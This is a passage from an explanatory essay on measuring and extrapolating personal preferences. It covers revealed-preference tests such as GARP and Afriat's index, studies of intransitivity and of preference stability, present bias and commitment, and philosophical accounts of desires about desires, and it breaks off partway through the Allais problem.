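if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ · xⱼ ≤ pⱼ · xᵢ.

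The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits it, so that each bundle the person bought has at least as much utility as anything else they could have afforded at the time. "Well-behaved" here means that utility rises with the amount of each good and has no sudden jumps. Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that the theorem covers any person who would always prefer some slightly different bundle to the one they have. Without a condition like this, no set of purchases could fail the test, because any purchases would fit a person who was indifferent between everything.

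Passing the test is evidence against cycles in a person's preferences, but not evidence that those preferences are complete. The person has to buy something each time, so a gap in their preferences would not show up in the data.

### Two purchases that conflict

Suppose that on Monday two goods cost 1 and 2, and a person buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. On Tuesday the prices are 2 and 1, and the same person buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second.

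| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 (bought) | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 (bought) |

The person bought a different bundle each day, paying 10 when the other would have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

Afriat's method of constructing a utility function shows why none fits these purchases. The method is to look for a utility level φ for each bundle and a positive number λ for each occasion, representing the value of an extra unit of money. For any two occasions s and t, these numbers must satisfy

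φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

With Monday as 1 and Tuesday as 2, this gives φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 2λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive.

A person who makes one small slip in a hundred purchases can fail GARP, so economists usually report how badly the purchases fail it. The most common measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. To calculate it, the analyst shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the person spent, and counts the chosen bundle as revealed preferred only to bundles that the smaller budget would have covered. In the example, each budget shrinks to 10e, and the rejected bundle costs 8. While e is above 0.8, each bundle is still revealed to be strictly better than the other. At e = 0.8, the rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the smaller budget, so each bundle is only revealed to be at least as good as the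 other. The person could be indifferent between them, so the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest e at which this happens, which here is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah explain the index as a measure of wasted money. With a score of 0.8, whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to the person, there is at least one day on which they could have been just as well off for about 20% less. There is also a function on which they never wasted much more than that. In this example, one such function is

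u(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂),

which gives both bundles a utility of 8. On this function, the person paid 10 on Monday for a level of satisfaction that they could have bought for 8, and did the same on Tuesday. A trader who knew their habits could have bought each bundle on the day it cost 8 and sold it to them on the day they were willing to pay 10, for a total profit of 4.

The index depends on the worst conflict in the data, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones. An alternative is to find the largest subset of the purchases that satisfies GARP, which is closely related to finding the ordering nearest to a person's choices.

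A high score is informative only if the person had a real chance to fail. If prices stay the same and a shopper spends twice as much as before, her two purchases can't conflict, because the larger budget covers everything in the smaller one. A useful test needs budgets that cross, so that each allows some bundles the other doesn't. Analysts check how demanding a test is by calculating the scores that random choices from the same budgets would get.

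### Dutch households and random choosers

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) applied the test to a broad sample of the public in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2014. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red account by choosing a place on a line on their screen. On one line, for example, they could have 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line changed from round to round, which changed how many red points participants gave up for each extra blue point. At the end, participants received the money from one randomly selected round, at four points to the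 euro.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove all contradictions. Choi and colleagues report in an appendix that 22.8% of participants had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for treating someone as a utility maximiser. For comparison, they simulated 25,000 people choosing at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones.

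Random choice scores 0.659 in this experiment, so a score of 0.881 is only about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. Still, most people's choices clearly reflected some ordering, even if few people followed one exactly.

Some groups were more consistent than others. Removing all contradictions required an average budget cut 3.3 percentage points larger for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes. The cut was also 2.6 points larger for people with low education than for those with high education, 2.4 points larger for women than for men, and 5.1 points larger for the oldest group than for the youngest. These gaps are small compared with the variation within each group.

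Choi and colleagues also looked at household wealth, using the score of whichever member was most involved in managing the household's money. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%. Adding past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the result. They conclude that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that also affects people's lives outside the experiment.

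That is plausible, though the study can't show that consistency causes wealth, because people who manage more money may get more practice at this sort of decision. Scores on a short reasoning test, a measure of general cognitive ability, were weakly correlated with the efficiency index (0.19). Controlling for them reduced the estimated link between consistency and wealth but didn't remove it.

An individual's rank on the index is also unreliable. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) split each Dutch participant's choices in two and scored the halves separately. Agreement between the two scores was 0.503, where 1 is perfect. In one of their own experiments, 148 people repeatedly decided how to share money with their best friend, using three different screen layouts. Agreement between the layouts was only about 0.4, even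 though the underlying problem was the same.

Nitsch and colleagues think the main reason is that people differ little in consistency, so small fluctuations can change how they rank. This is a serious problem for research that compares people. It matters less to someone extrapolating one person's values, who needs to know whether that person's own choices fit an ordering.

### The same people in the supermarket

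If consistency were a general trait, people who chose consistently in an experiment should also do so in a shop. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports a direct test of this on 1,055 frequent supermarket shoppers in China. In an experiment much like the Dutch one, they divided 100 tokens between two risky accounts in each of 22 rounds. The researchers also had 24 months of the same people's purchase records, and treated each month's spending on meat and vegetables as one choice.

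The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 for choices about risky tokens in the experiment and 0.946 for supermarket purchases of foods such as pork and cabbage. But there was essentially no correlation between a person's scores in the two settings.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 302 other shoppers made risky choices, shared money with a stranger, and divided a budget between ham and tomatoes. Consistency in the risky choices had a correlation of 0.41 with consistency in sharing and 0.31 with consistency in the food choices. The correlation between sharing and food was 0.25. In the supermarket records, correlations in consistency ranged from about −0.05 to 0.17 between pairs of food categories, and from 0.11 to 0.19 between periods.

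The high average score in the supermarket may also overstate how consistent shoppers were. To check this, the researchers kept each shopper's monthly budgets but shuffled the proportions of meat and vegetables between months. They classed a person as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. In the experiment with tokens, 77% of people passed, but only 23% passed in the supermarket, and those who had passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass there. For most shoppers, then, pairing the proportions with a different month's prices made little difference to the score. They may have bought roughly the same mixture each month out of habit.

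Some of the inconsistency probably came from changing circumstances. Shoppers put more weight on vegetables in spring, and their preferences differed between meal times and other hours. The average score within each season was at least 0.995, but combining spring with autumn purchases produced more conflict than combining two random sets of months. An analyst who pooled the seasons might mistake a seasonal preference, such as wanting fresh asparagus in April, for a contradiction.

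Some of the agreement between tasks in the experiment may have come from rules of thumb. About a quarter of the 302 shoppers tended to pick options near the middle when prices were similar. Of those who did this with risky tokens, 45% also did it when sharing with a stranger, compared with 20% of the other shoppers. This habit can make a person look consistent across tasks because the screens look alike.

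The Dutch link with wealth and the Chinese results are compatible if consistency consists of several skills, as the Chinese study suggests. Dividing points between risky accounts is more like managing savings than buying dinner. A good score for financial choices is therefore only weak evidence that a person chooses consistently between, say, privacy and safety, so anyone extrapolating that person's values needs to test each kind of choice separately.

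### Tversky's five gambles

Budget experiments mostly detect inconsistency without showing what caused it. Psychologists have tried to produce cycles deliberately by designing options that should lead people to use different rules for different pairs. Tversky (1969) began this line of research with *Intransitivity of Preferences*. His best-known experiment used five gambles, each with a chance of winning a single prize and otherwise nothing.

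| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chance of winning as a coloured section of a disc, without a number. The sections for neighbouring gambles look almost the same size, so a person may ignore the odds and choose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in odds between A and E is easy to see, and the person may now think it matters more than an extra dollar in prize money. Choosing E over A completes the cycle. The shopper with the Christmas ornaments also got into a cycle by attending only to differences she noticed.

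Tversky picked eight students who had seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary session, and gave them each pair many times. Repetition was necessary because, as he pointed out, people offered the same two options repeatedly often choose one on some occasions and the other on others. He therefore defined preference in terms of probability. Let P(A, B) be the probability that a person chooses A over B. His criterion, *weak stochastic transitivity*, is that

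if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

He reported that under these conditions students violated the rule consistently and in the direction he had predicted. But because he had selected the participants and designed the gambles to produce cycles, the experiment could show only that cycles were possible, not how common they are.

### A cycle or a change of mind

The criterion also has a flaw, because a person can violate it without ever having a cyclic preference. For example, someone whose mood varies might rank three options A, B, C from best to worst on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive. But she prefers A to B on two-thirds of occasions, and likewise B to C and C to A, so her average choices form a cycle.

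Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober built their reanalysis on this possibility in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). If a person always chooses according to some transitive ranking, but the ranking may vary from one choice to the next, then for any three options

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

This holds because each probability is 1 or 0 in any single ranking, so the left side could exceed 1 only if A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, which no ranking allows. An average over several rankings can't exceed 1 either. The woman with three moods passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C nine times in ten, but A over C only once in ten, would score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so no mixture of transitive rankings could explain those choices.

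Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people or animals with supposedly intransitive preferences. They concluded that the studies lacked unambiguous evidence of intransitivity.

Their test can miss real cycles. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse cycle on the other half. Every probability is ½, and so is the left side of the inequality, so the person passes although their preferences are cyclic every day. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, Birnbaum (2011) instead assumes that a person has one true set of preferences during each block of questions and sometimes answers wrongly by accident. An experimenter can ask each question twice within a block to estimate how often such accidents happen, then check whether complete cycles occur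 more often than the accidents would produce.

Birnbaum had already used this approach on gambles like Tversky's. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) objected that Tversky's statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true orderings. Their experiments and later replications, including one by Regenwetter's group, found few people who showed the cycle Tversky had described.

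More recent work has given the other side better evidence. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in probability. A simple version uses three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Each lottery has an average prize of $5. If one draws a prize from each lottery separately, A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. A person who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay the larger amount will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna used lotteries designed on this principle and found that such a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on random variation among transitive rankings.

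In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, as in Tversky's explanation. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. This suggests that people who violate the rule often do so because of how they compare options, not by chance. It is not conclusive evidence of cycles, since the woman with three moods violates the rule too.

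On the present evidence, some people have real cycles among options carefully designed to produce them, and nobody has shown that cycles are common elsewhere. This is only partly good news for extrapolation, because the defence based on varying rankings preserves transitivity by giving the person several orderings. If the woman with three moods asked someone to act on her preferences, that person would still have to decide which mood to follow. An analyst testing one person should therefore repeat the important questions in separate sessions and keep the full pattern of answers from each, because the analyst cannot always tell from percentages alone whether the person has a cycle or changes her mind.

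### What a high score leaves open

A person can get a perfect score by following a foolish rule. In the Dutch experiment, anyone who put every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, would maximise the utility function u = blue points and score 1. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so in many rounds that person would be buying the more expensive points for no benefit. Choi and colleagues found that 29 of their 1,182 participants almost always chose the same end of the line.

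To detect mistakes like this, they added a mirror image of every choice to the data. If blue and red are equally likely to pay, 2 blue points and 4 red points offer the same prospects as 4 blue and 2 red. Suppose a person buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). The mirror image is buying (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), and these are the two conflicting purchases from the earlier example. This one choice therefore reduces the efficiency index to 0.8, because the person paid 10 for prospects they could have had for 8. With the mirror images included, the average score in the Dutch sample fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Much of what had looked like good sense was participants consistently buying something worse than they could have had for the same money.

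Economists call an option like this *stochastically dominated* because another available option offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amounts. A rule against choosing such options limits what it makes sense to want, which GARP does not do. Most people would probably call these choices errors if someone pointed them out, but showing that people commit violations does not show that they regret them.

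A high score also covers only the comparisons the person made. To test the supermarket purchases, the researchers had to assume that a shopper's ranking of meat and vegetables doesn't depend on what else she buys. Her score doesn't measure how she would trade food against rent or free time. She could rank dinners consistently, and holidays too, without having a settled view about how many good dinners a holiday is worth. Much of extrapolating her values would consist of making comparisons like that.

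Finally, coherent preferences need not satisfy *expected utility*, Savage's rule of weighting utilities by probabilities. When a person with a smooth utility function u and an aversion to risk divides money between two accounts, the theory requires

(μ₁ u′(x₁)) / (μ₂ u′(x₂)) = p₁ / p₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities that each account pays, and u′ is the value of a little more money in that account. (The formula applies when the person puts something in both accounts.) This is a demand about how people respond to relative prices, and it is much stricter than avoiding contradictions. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023) analysed three experiments with over 1,000 people each, including the Dutch one. Many participants with an efficiency index close to 1 were far from satisfying expected utility.

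How far people's choices depart from expected utility depends on the measure. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, calculated versions of the efficiency index for 644 of the Dutch participants. The average was 0.884 for GARP alone, 0.754 when they also required people to avoid dominated options, and 0.752 when they required expected utility. By this measure, requiring expected utility is barely stricter than requiring people to avoid dominated options. Echenique and colleagues object that shrinking a budget is the wrong way to measure departures from expected utility, because it leaves relative prices unchanged. They instead measure how much prices, beliefs or utilities would have to change to make the choices fit.

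An analyst who assumes a particular form of utility can also mistake an unusual ordering for carelessness. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi fitted a standard model of risk attitudes that allowed for random error to choices from four studies. Among 208 people with no detectable inconsistency, estimates of random error were higher for those whose preferences the model described badly. These people had chosen coherently, but the model could not represent their ordering.

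## Checking whether a preference lasts and whether it prevails over rival desires

A person who passes every test of consistency on Monday can still give different answers on Friday. Suppose that in each of five sessions an analyst offers someone the same choice between A and B twice, first a week ahead and then when B, the more tempting option, is within reach. The answers could vary in three ways.

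| Kind of change | Answers, session by session | Share matching the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | AB, AA, BA, AA, BA | 70% |
| Lasting change of view | AA, AA, BB, BB, BB | 60% |
| Predictable reversal | AB, AB, AB, AB, AB | 50% |

Random variation in a person's answers suggests that they are close to indifferent, were distracted, or have no real opinion. Repeating the question would show how far they lean towards one option, but an extrapolation of their values shouldn't depend heavily on the answer.

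If a person's view has changed lastingly, averaging their answers would produce a mild preference for B that they have never held. The analyst needs to know why the view changed. The later answer is better evidence of what the person wants if they learned something, but it may be worse evidence if they were depressed in the later sessions.

In a predictable reversal, the person always plans on A and always takes B. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is muddle without spread. More data would only confirm the pattern, so the analyst has to decide whether A or B should count. This person has the lowest score in the table despite being the easiest to predict, so a single measure of stability can mislead.

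### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral choices change over a couple of weeks. They described pairs of imaginary patients and asked participants which patient should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, including how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life a transplant would add, and how many violent crimes the patient had committed. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, with about two days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order to make them hard to recognise. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

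Some of the repeated pairs were easier than others. In one, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B was ahead on the other seven facts. In the hardest pairs, each patient was ahead on four of the eight facts.

The researchers' first measure, *response stability*, applies to the repeated pairs:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the pair.

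Someone who chose patient A on eight occasions out of ten would score 0.8. On average, people departed from their more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs. People who took more facts into account also changed their answers more often, and people who took longer to answer did too, to a smaller extent. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't fully explain the changes.

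Their other measure, *model stability*, concerns how a person weighs the facts. For each session, they fitted a statistical model to the person's 60 choices. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agreed on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score would be 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model fitted to only 60 choices is imprecise, so two sessions could produce different models even if the person's priorities stayed the same. The decline over time is therefore better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself.

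The two measures usually agreed. When Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each, 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. Another 55 had fairly stable models but unstable answers. They seemed to weigh many facts in much the same way each time but still changed their answers to particular pairs.

Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained an AI model on part of each person's data, its error rate on the rest was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Part of this gap is inevitable, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question both ways. The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since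 training, and the increase was clear for three of the four sessions used. It was smaller for everyone else.

None of this shows which changes an analyst should respect. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts over the sessions. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers better evidence, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. An analyst could also bring the person back after a rest and ask only a few questions. Someone who took shortcuts because they were tired should then use more facts again.

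### Attitudes to risk over the years

Values have little time to change in two weeks, but researchers have data on attitudes to risk over much longer periods. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents in total. They estimated each measure's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

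| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about attitude | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 |
| Questions about habits | How often did you drink last week? | 0.60 |
| Choice tasks | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 |

A person's choice between two bets is good evidence of how they rank those bets, but a few lottery choices are poor evidence of a lasting attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that someone answering a general question about risk can draw on memories of many past decisions, whereas a choice task needs many rounds to give as much information. But people may also just repeat a settled picture of themselves as cautious or daring, whatever they actually do.

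The evidence that different measures of risk preference capture the same attitude is weak. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Random error explained little of this disagreement. An analyst should therefore be wary of using a person's investments to infer what risks they would take with their health.

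Answers to questions about attitudes and habits were also less closely correlated when more years passed between surveys. These correlations show whether people keep their position relative to others. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, so extrapolating one person's values requires repeated measurements of that person. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of 2,266 people during 2020, when their patience and aversion to risk shifted along with the daily change in COVID-19 hospitalisations. An analyst who questioned them on only one day might have mistaken a reaction to the news for a lasting attitude.

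### How nearness reverses a ranking

Economists' standard model of patience is *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward's value by a constant δ for each day of delay. Suppose Maya can have a treat worth 8 to her on day 30, or one worth 10 on day 31. On day 0, she compares 8δ³⁰ with 10δ³¹. Dividing both by δ³⁰ gives 8 and 10δ, the same values she will compare on day 30. She will therefore still prefer the treat she preferred on day 0.

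The most common model of temptation adds a second number, β, which reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. A β below 1 represents *present bias*. To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ be 1 and β be 0.75.

| When Maya decides | Value of the smaller treat | Value of the larger treat | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | The larger |
| Day 30 | 8 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | The smaller |

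She has learned nothing new about the treats, but one of them is now immediate.

A β of 0.75 is realistic. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.750 for rewards other than money. For money, their estimate was 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting. With a β of 0.938, Maya would value the larger treat at 9.38 on day 30 and would wait for it. When δ is 1, a reversal happens only if the smaller reward is worth less than the larger one but more than β times its value. Ordinary present bias can therefore reverse decisions between rewards of fairly similar value, but it shouldn't make someone give up something they value ten times as much.

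### Groceries and tedious work

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, tested for such reversals among 389 grocery customers in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, who did not know they were in an experiment. Customers chose from a list of 20 foods for free delivery a week later. When the delivery arrived, the driver unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items. Customers could have ordered any of the resulting combinations the week before.

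In the first week, 46% of participants exchanged at least one item. Their new selections contained less fruit and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Some people's circumstances had probably changed during the week, but that wouldn't explain why the exchanges tended in the same direction.

*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) found less inconsistency in food choices than other studies had. It analysed 3,666 choices at a college canteen and found no inconsistency over time in how healthy people's whole meals were. Diners balanced less healthy dishes in one category with healthier ones in another. An analyst who looked only at the main course might see someone give in to temptation and overlook the fruit they had chosen for dessert. Reversals over food were also unrelated to reversals over money.

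In *Working Over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked people to divide tedious tasks between dates, both in advance and when the work was due. Present bias led 33% of participants to put off more work when it was due than they had planned to in advance, yet 59% accepted an offer to bind themselves to their earlier decisions.

These experiments may underestimate temptation, because researchers often pick one of a person's choices at random and carry out only that one. Someone who chooses to work less today knows the choice may not count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found much greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect.

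### Agreeing to be bound

Someone who expects to give in to temptation may try to prevent it, for example by giving a friend their car keys before a party. If they go to some trouble or expense to do this, it seems to show they side with their plan over the temptation.

Few people pay to commit themselves in advance. In an experiment reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), 10% of participants paid $1 to do so, while 14.4% paid $1 to keep their options open. Most researchers offer commitment for free, although people may lose money if they break their promise. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, list 33 studies of such offers. When the offer involved a penalty, an average of 22% accepted if they risked their own money, and 47% if the money came from the researchers.

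Accepting a commitment contract is also weak evidence of wanting to be bound. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, so its only attraction should be the pressure to exercise, and 49% of members chose it. But 31% also accepted a condition to go 11 times or fewer, and two-thirds of that group had accepted the condition to go at least 12 times, although no sensible exercise plan would require both.

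Some members probably misjudged the offers or simply liked saying yes. Even unbiased mistakes can make an unpopular option look popular. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option, then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14,

so 14% will sign, and most of those who do will not want the contract.

People may refuse to restrict their future choices even if they don't side with the temptation. When Sadoff and colleagues later let customers give up the chance to exchange food, 60% of those who had kept to their original order gave it up, compared with 44% of those who had made exchanges. The people who could have benefited most from the restriction were less likely to choose it, perhaps because they didn't expect to change their minds. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) also reports that borrowers were overoptimistic and that present bias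 had little connection with choosing a repayment schedule.

Choices about commitment contracts may be more informative once people have experience with them. According to Carrera and colleagues, an earlier study of data-entry workers found that those with more present bias were more likely to choose commitment, but only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly.

### Desires about desires

Maya's behaviour shows that she wants one thing in advance and another at the time, but not whether she regards either desire as an intrusion. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used people's desires about their own desires to explain how someone can be moved by a desire that is not fully their own.

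Harry Frankfurt imagined two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants a different desire to guide what he does, so he takes the drug against his own will. The willing addict is content to act on his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. An observer could watch both men take the drug every day without discovering this difference.

The desire a person wants to act on matters, not merely the desires they want to have. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt called wanting to act on a particular desire a "second-order volition", using "volition" differently from Yudkowsky.

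An analyst of the grocery experiment should therefore ask customers how they feel about being someone who makes exchanges. One customer may wish crisps didn't tempt her. Another may like waiting until she is hungry to decide what to eat, and regard last week's order as a guess. The same exchange would then be a lapse for the first customer and a considered choice for the second.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so we still need a reason why it should prevail over a craving it conflicts with. A third desire, about the second, would need the same justification. Watson thought we should look instead at what a person judges to be worthwhile.

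In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared examining a desire to checking a sum. A person could always check the sum again, but can reasonably stop once they are confident of the answer. Similarly, someone can commit to a desire without reservation and expect further reflection to support it. That is a plausible answer for the unwilling addict, but it doesn't help the version of Fred who wants to be both forgiving and faithful to a code of revenge, because he has reservations about committing to either.

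Desires about desires can also come from fear or shame. A gay man who grew up in a hostile community may sincerely want to stop wanting men. At 18, Frankfurt's test would classify his attraction to men as foreign to him, but by 30 he may see the shame as foreign instead.

### Should the planner always win?

There is a good case for favoring the preferences people form in advance. Someone choosing in advance can compare the options while neither is close enough to distort the comparison. Maya prefers the larger treat every day from day 0 to day 29, and the smaller one only on day 30. Long projects, such as earning a degree or raising a child, would be impossible if each day's impulse could cancel them. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026) treats present bias as a cognitive bias that often leads people to act against their own interests, and economists commonly judge welfare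 by the preferences people have in advance.

Sadoff and colleagues call that practice "simply tradition". They instead estimated how much people valued nutritional characteristics, using only the foods that each person had chosen on both occasions or rejected on both, and judged the exchanges by those values. By this standard, about half of the people who made exchanges were worse off for it, so the planner's choice was better in only about half of the cases. This method works for groceries because foods share measurable characteristics. It would be much harder to apply to someone who plans to put work first but keeps choosing to spend time with their family.

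Planners also make factual mistakes. Without payment for attendance, the gym members predicted they would go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. In an effort experiment, the economist Matthew Gibson found that present bias could not be the only cause of people's reversals, and that his results were consistent with overoptimism about the future. If a woman plans to exercise every day because she wrongly expects to have free evenings, she might have wanted to abandon the plan had she known her schedule. In that case, her plan is a mistake like Fred's choice of box A.

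Sometimes a person's impulse is better than their considered judgement. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's sympathy is a response to Jim's humanity, which his explicit moral beliefs leave out. An analyst who always sided with considered judgement would extrapolate the beliefs Huck learned from a slave-owning society and discard his sympathy.

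In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Michael Bratman suggested a more selective rule, that it makes sense to keep to a plan if at the end you would be glad you had kept to it and would regret it if you had given in. This would support most attempts to quit smoking, but not a plan to work through every holiday. But the answer can depend on when the person looks back. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that guilt about indulgence tends to fade with time, while regret about missed pleasures grows. A student who feels guilty in January for having enjoyed the winter break may wish, years later, that she had enjoyed it more.

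### Testing for a dominant preference

Keswani and colleagues define a person's "dominant response" as the patient that person chose at least half the time. With two patients, even someone who decides by tossing a coin has at least one dominant response. To be dominant in the sense that matters for extrapolation, a preference must reliably prevail over desires that really compete with it.

The analyst needs to find occasions when the person felt a conflict between desires. A man who has never been offered a bribe hasn't shown that his honesty is stronger than his greed. Better evidence would be that he refused bribes when he was in debt, when nobody would have found out, and when the money was in front of him, and that he also said in a survey that he would refuse. Larger bribes would show how much temptation his honesty can withstand.

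A short run of successes proves less than it seems to. Suppose a preference wins each conflict with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It will win ten in a row with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so a perfect record over ten occasions is quite compatible with failing one time in ten. It would take 29 successes in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Few people face the same serious temptation 29 times under observation, and their conflicts are rarely independent, since one bad month can produce several failures. An analyst will usually have to combine a small number of observed conflicts with the person's own account of others.

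A person may reject even a preference that always prevails. An addict who never resists a drug might still wish every day that he could. The safest preferences to extrapolate are those that prevail in real conflicts and that the person wants to act on. Harsanyi's addict, who seeks help but seldom resists, has no such preference about the drug. An accurate record of what he wants would include his desire to take the drug, his desire to resist it, the circumstances in which each prevails, and the fact that he sought help only with resisting.

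## Telling a mistake from a considered preference

An analyst who finds two of a person's choices in conflict can treat the conflict as an error to remove or as part of what the person wants. Much of value extrapolation depends on judging this correctly. Suppose someone learns that she prefers one holiday to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and says she must have been careless. Extrapolation will remove the circle, because she rejects it once she sees it. But if she understands the circle and stands by it, her better-informed preferences are inconsistent too, and more knowledge won't produce a single ranking. Preference purification usually assumes that people would reject their inconsistencies, as in the first case. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people their own inconsistencies and letting them choose again.

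### The Allais problem

The best-known test case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the version that Leonard Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each gamble pays a prize that depends on the number.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
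| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

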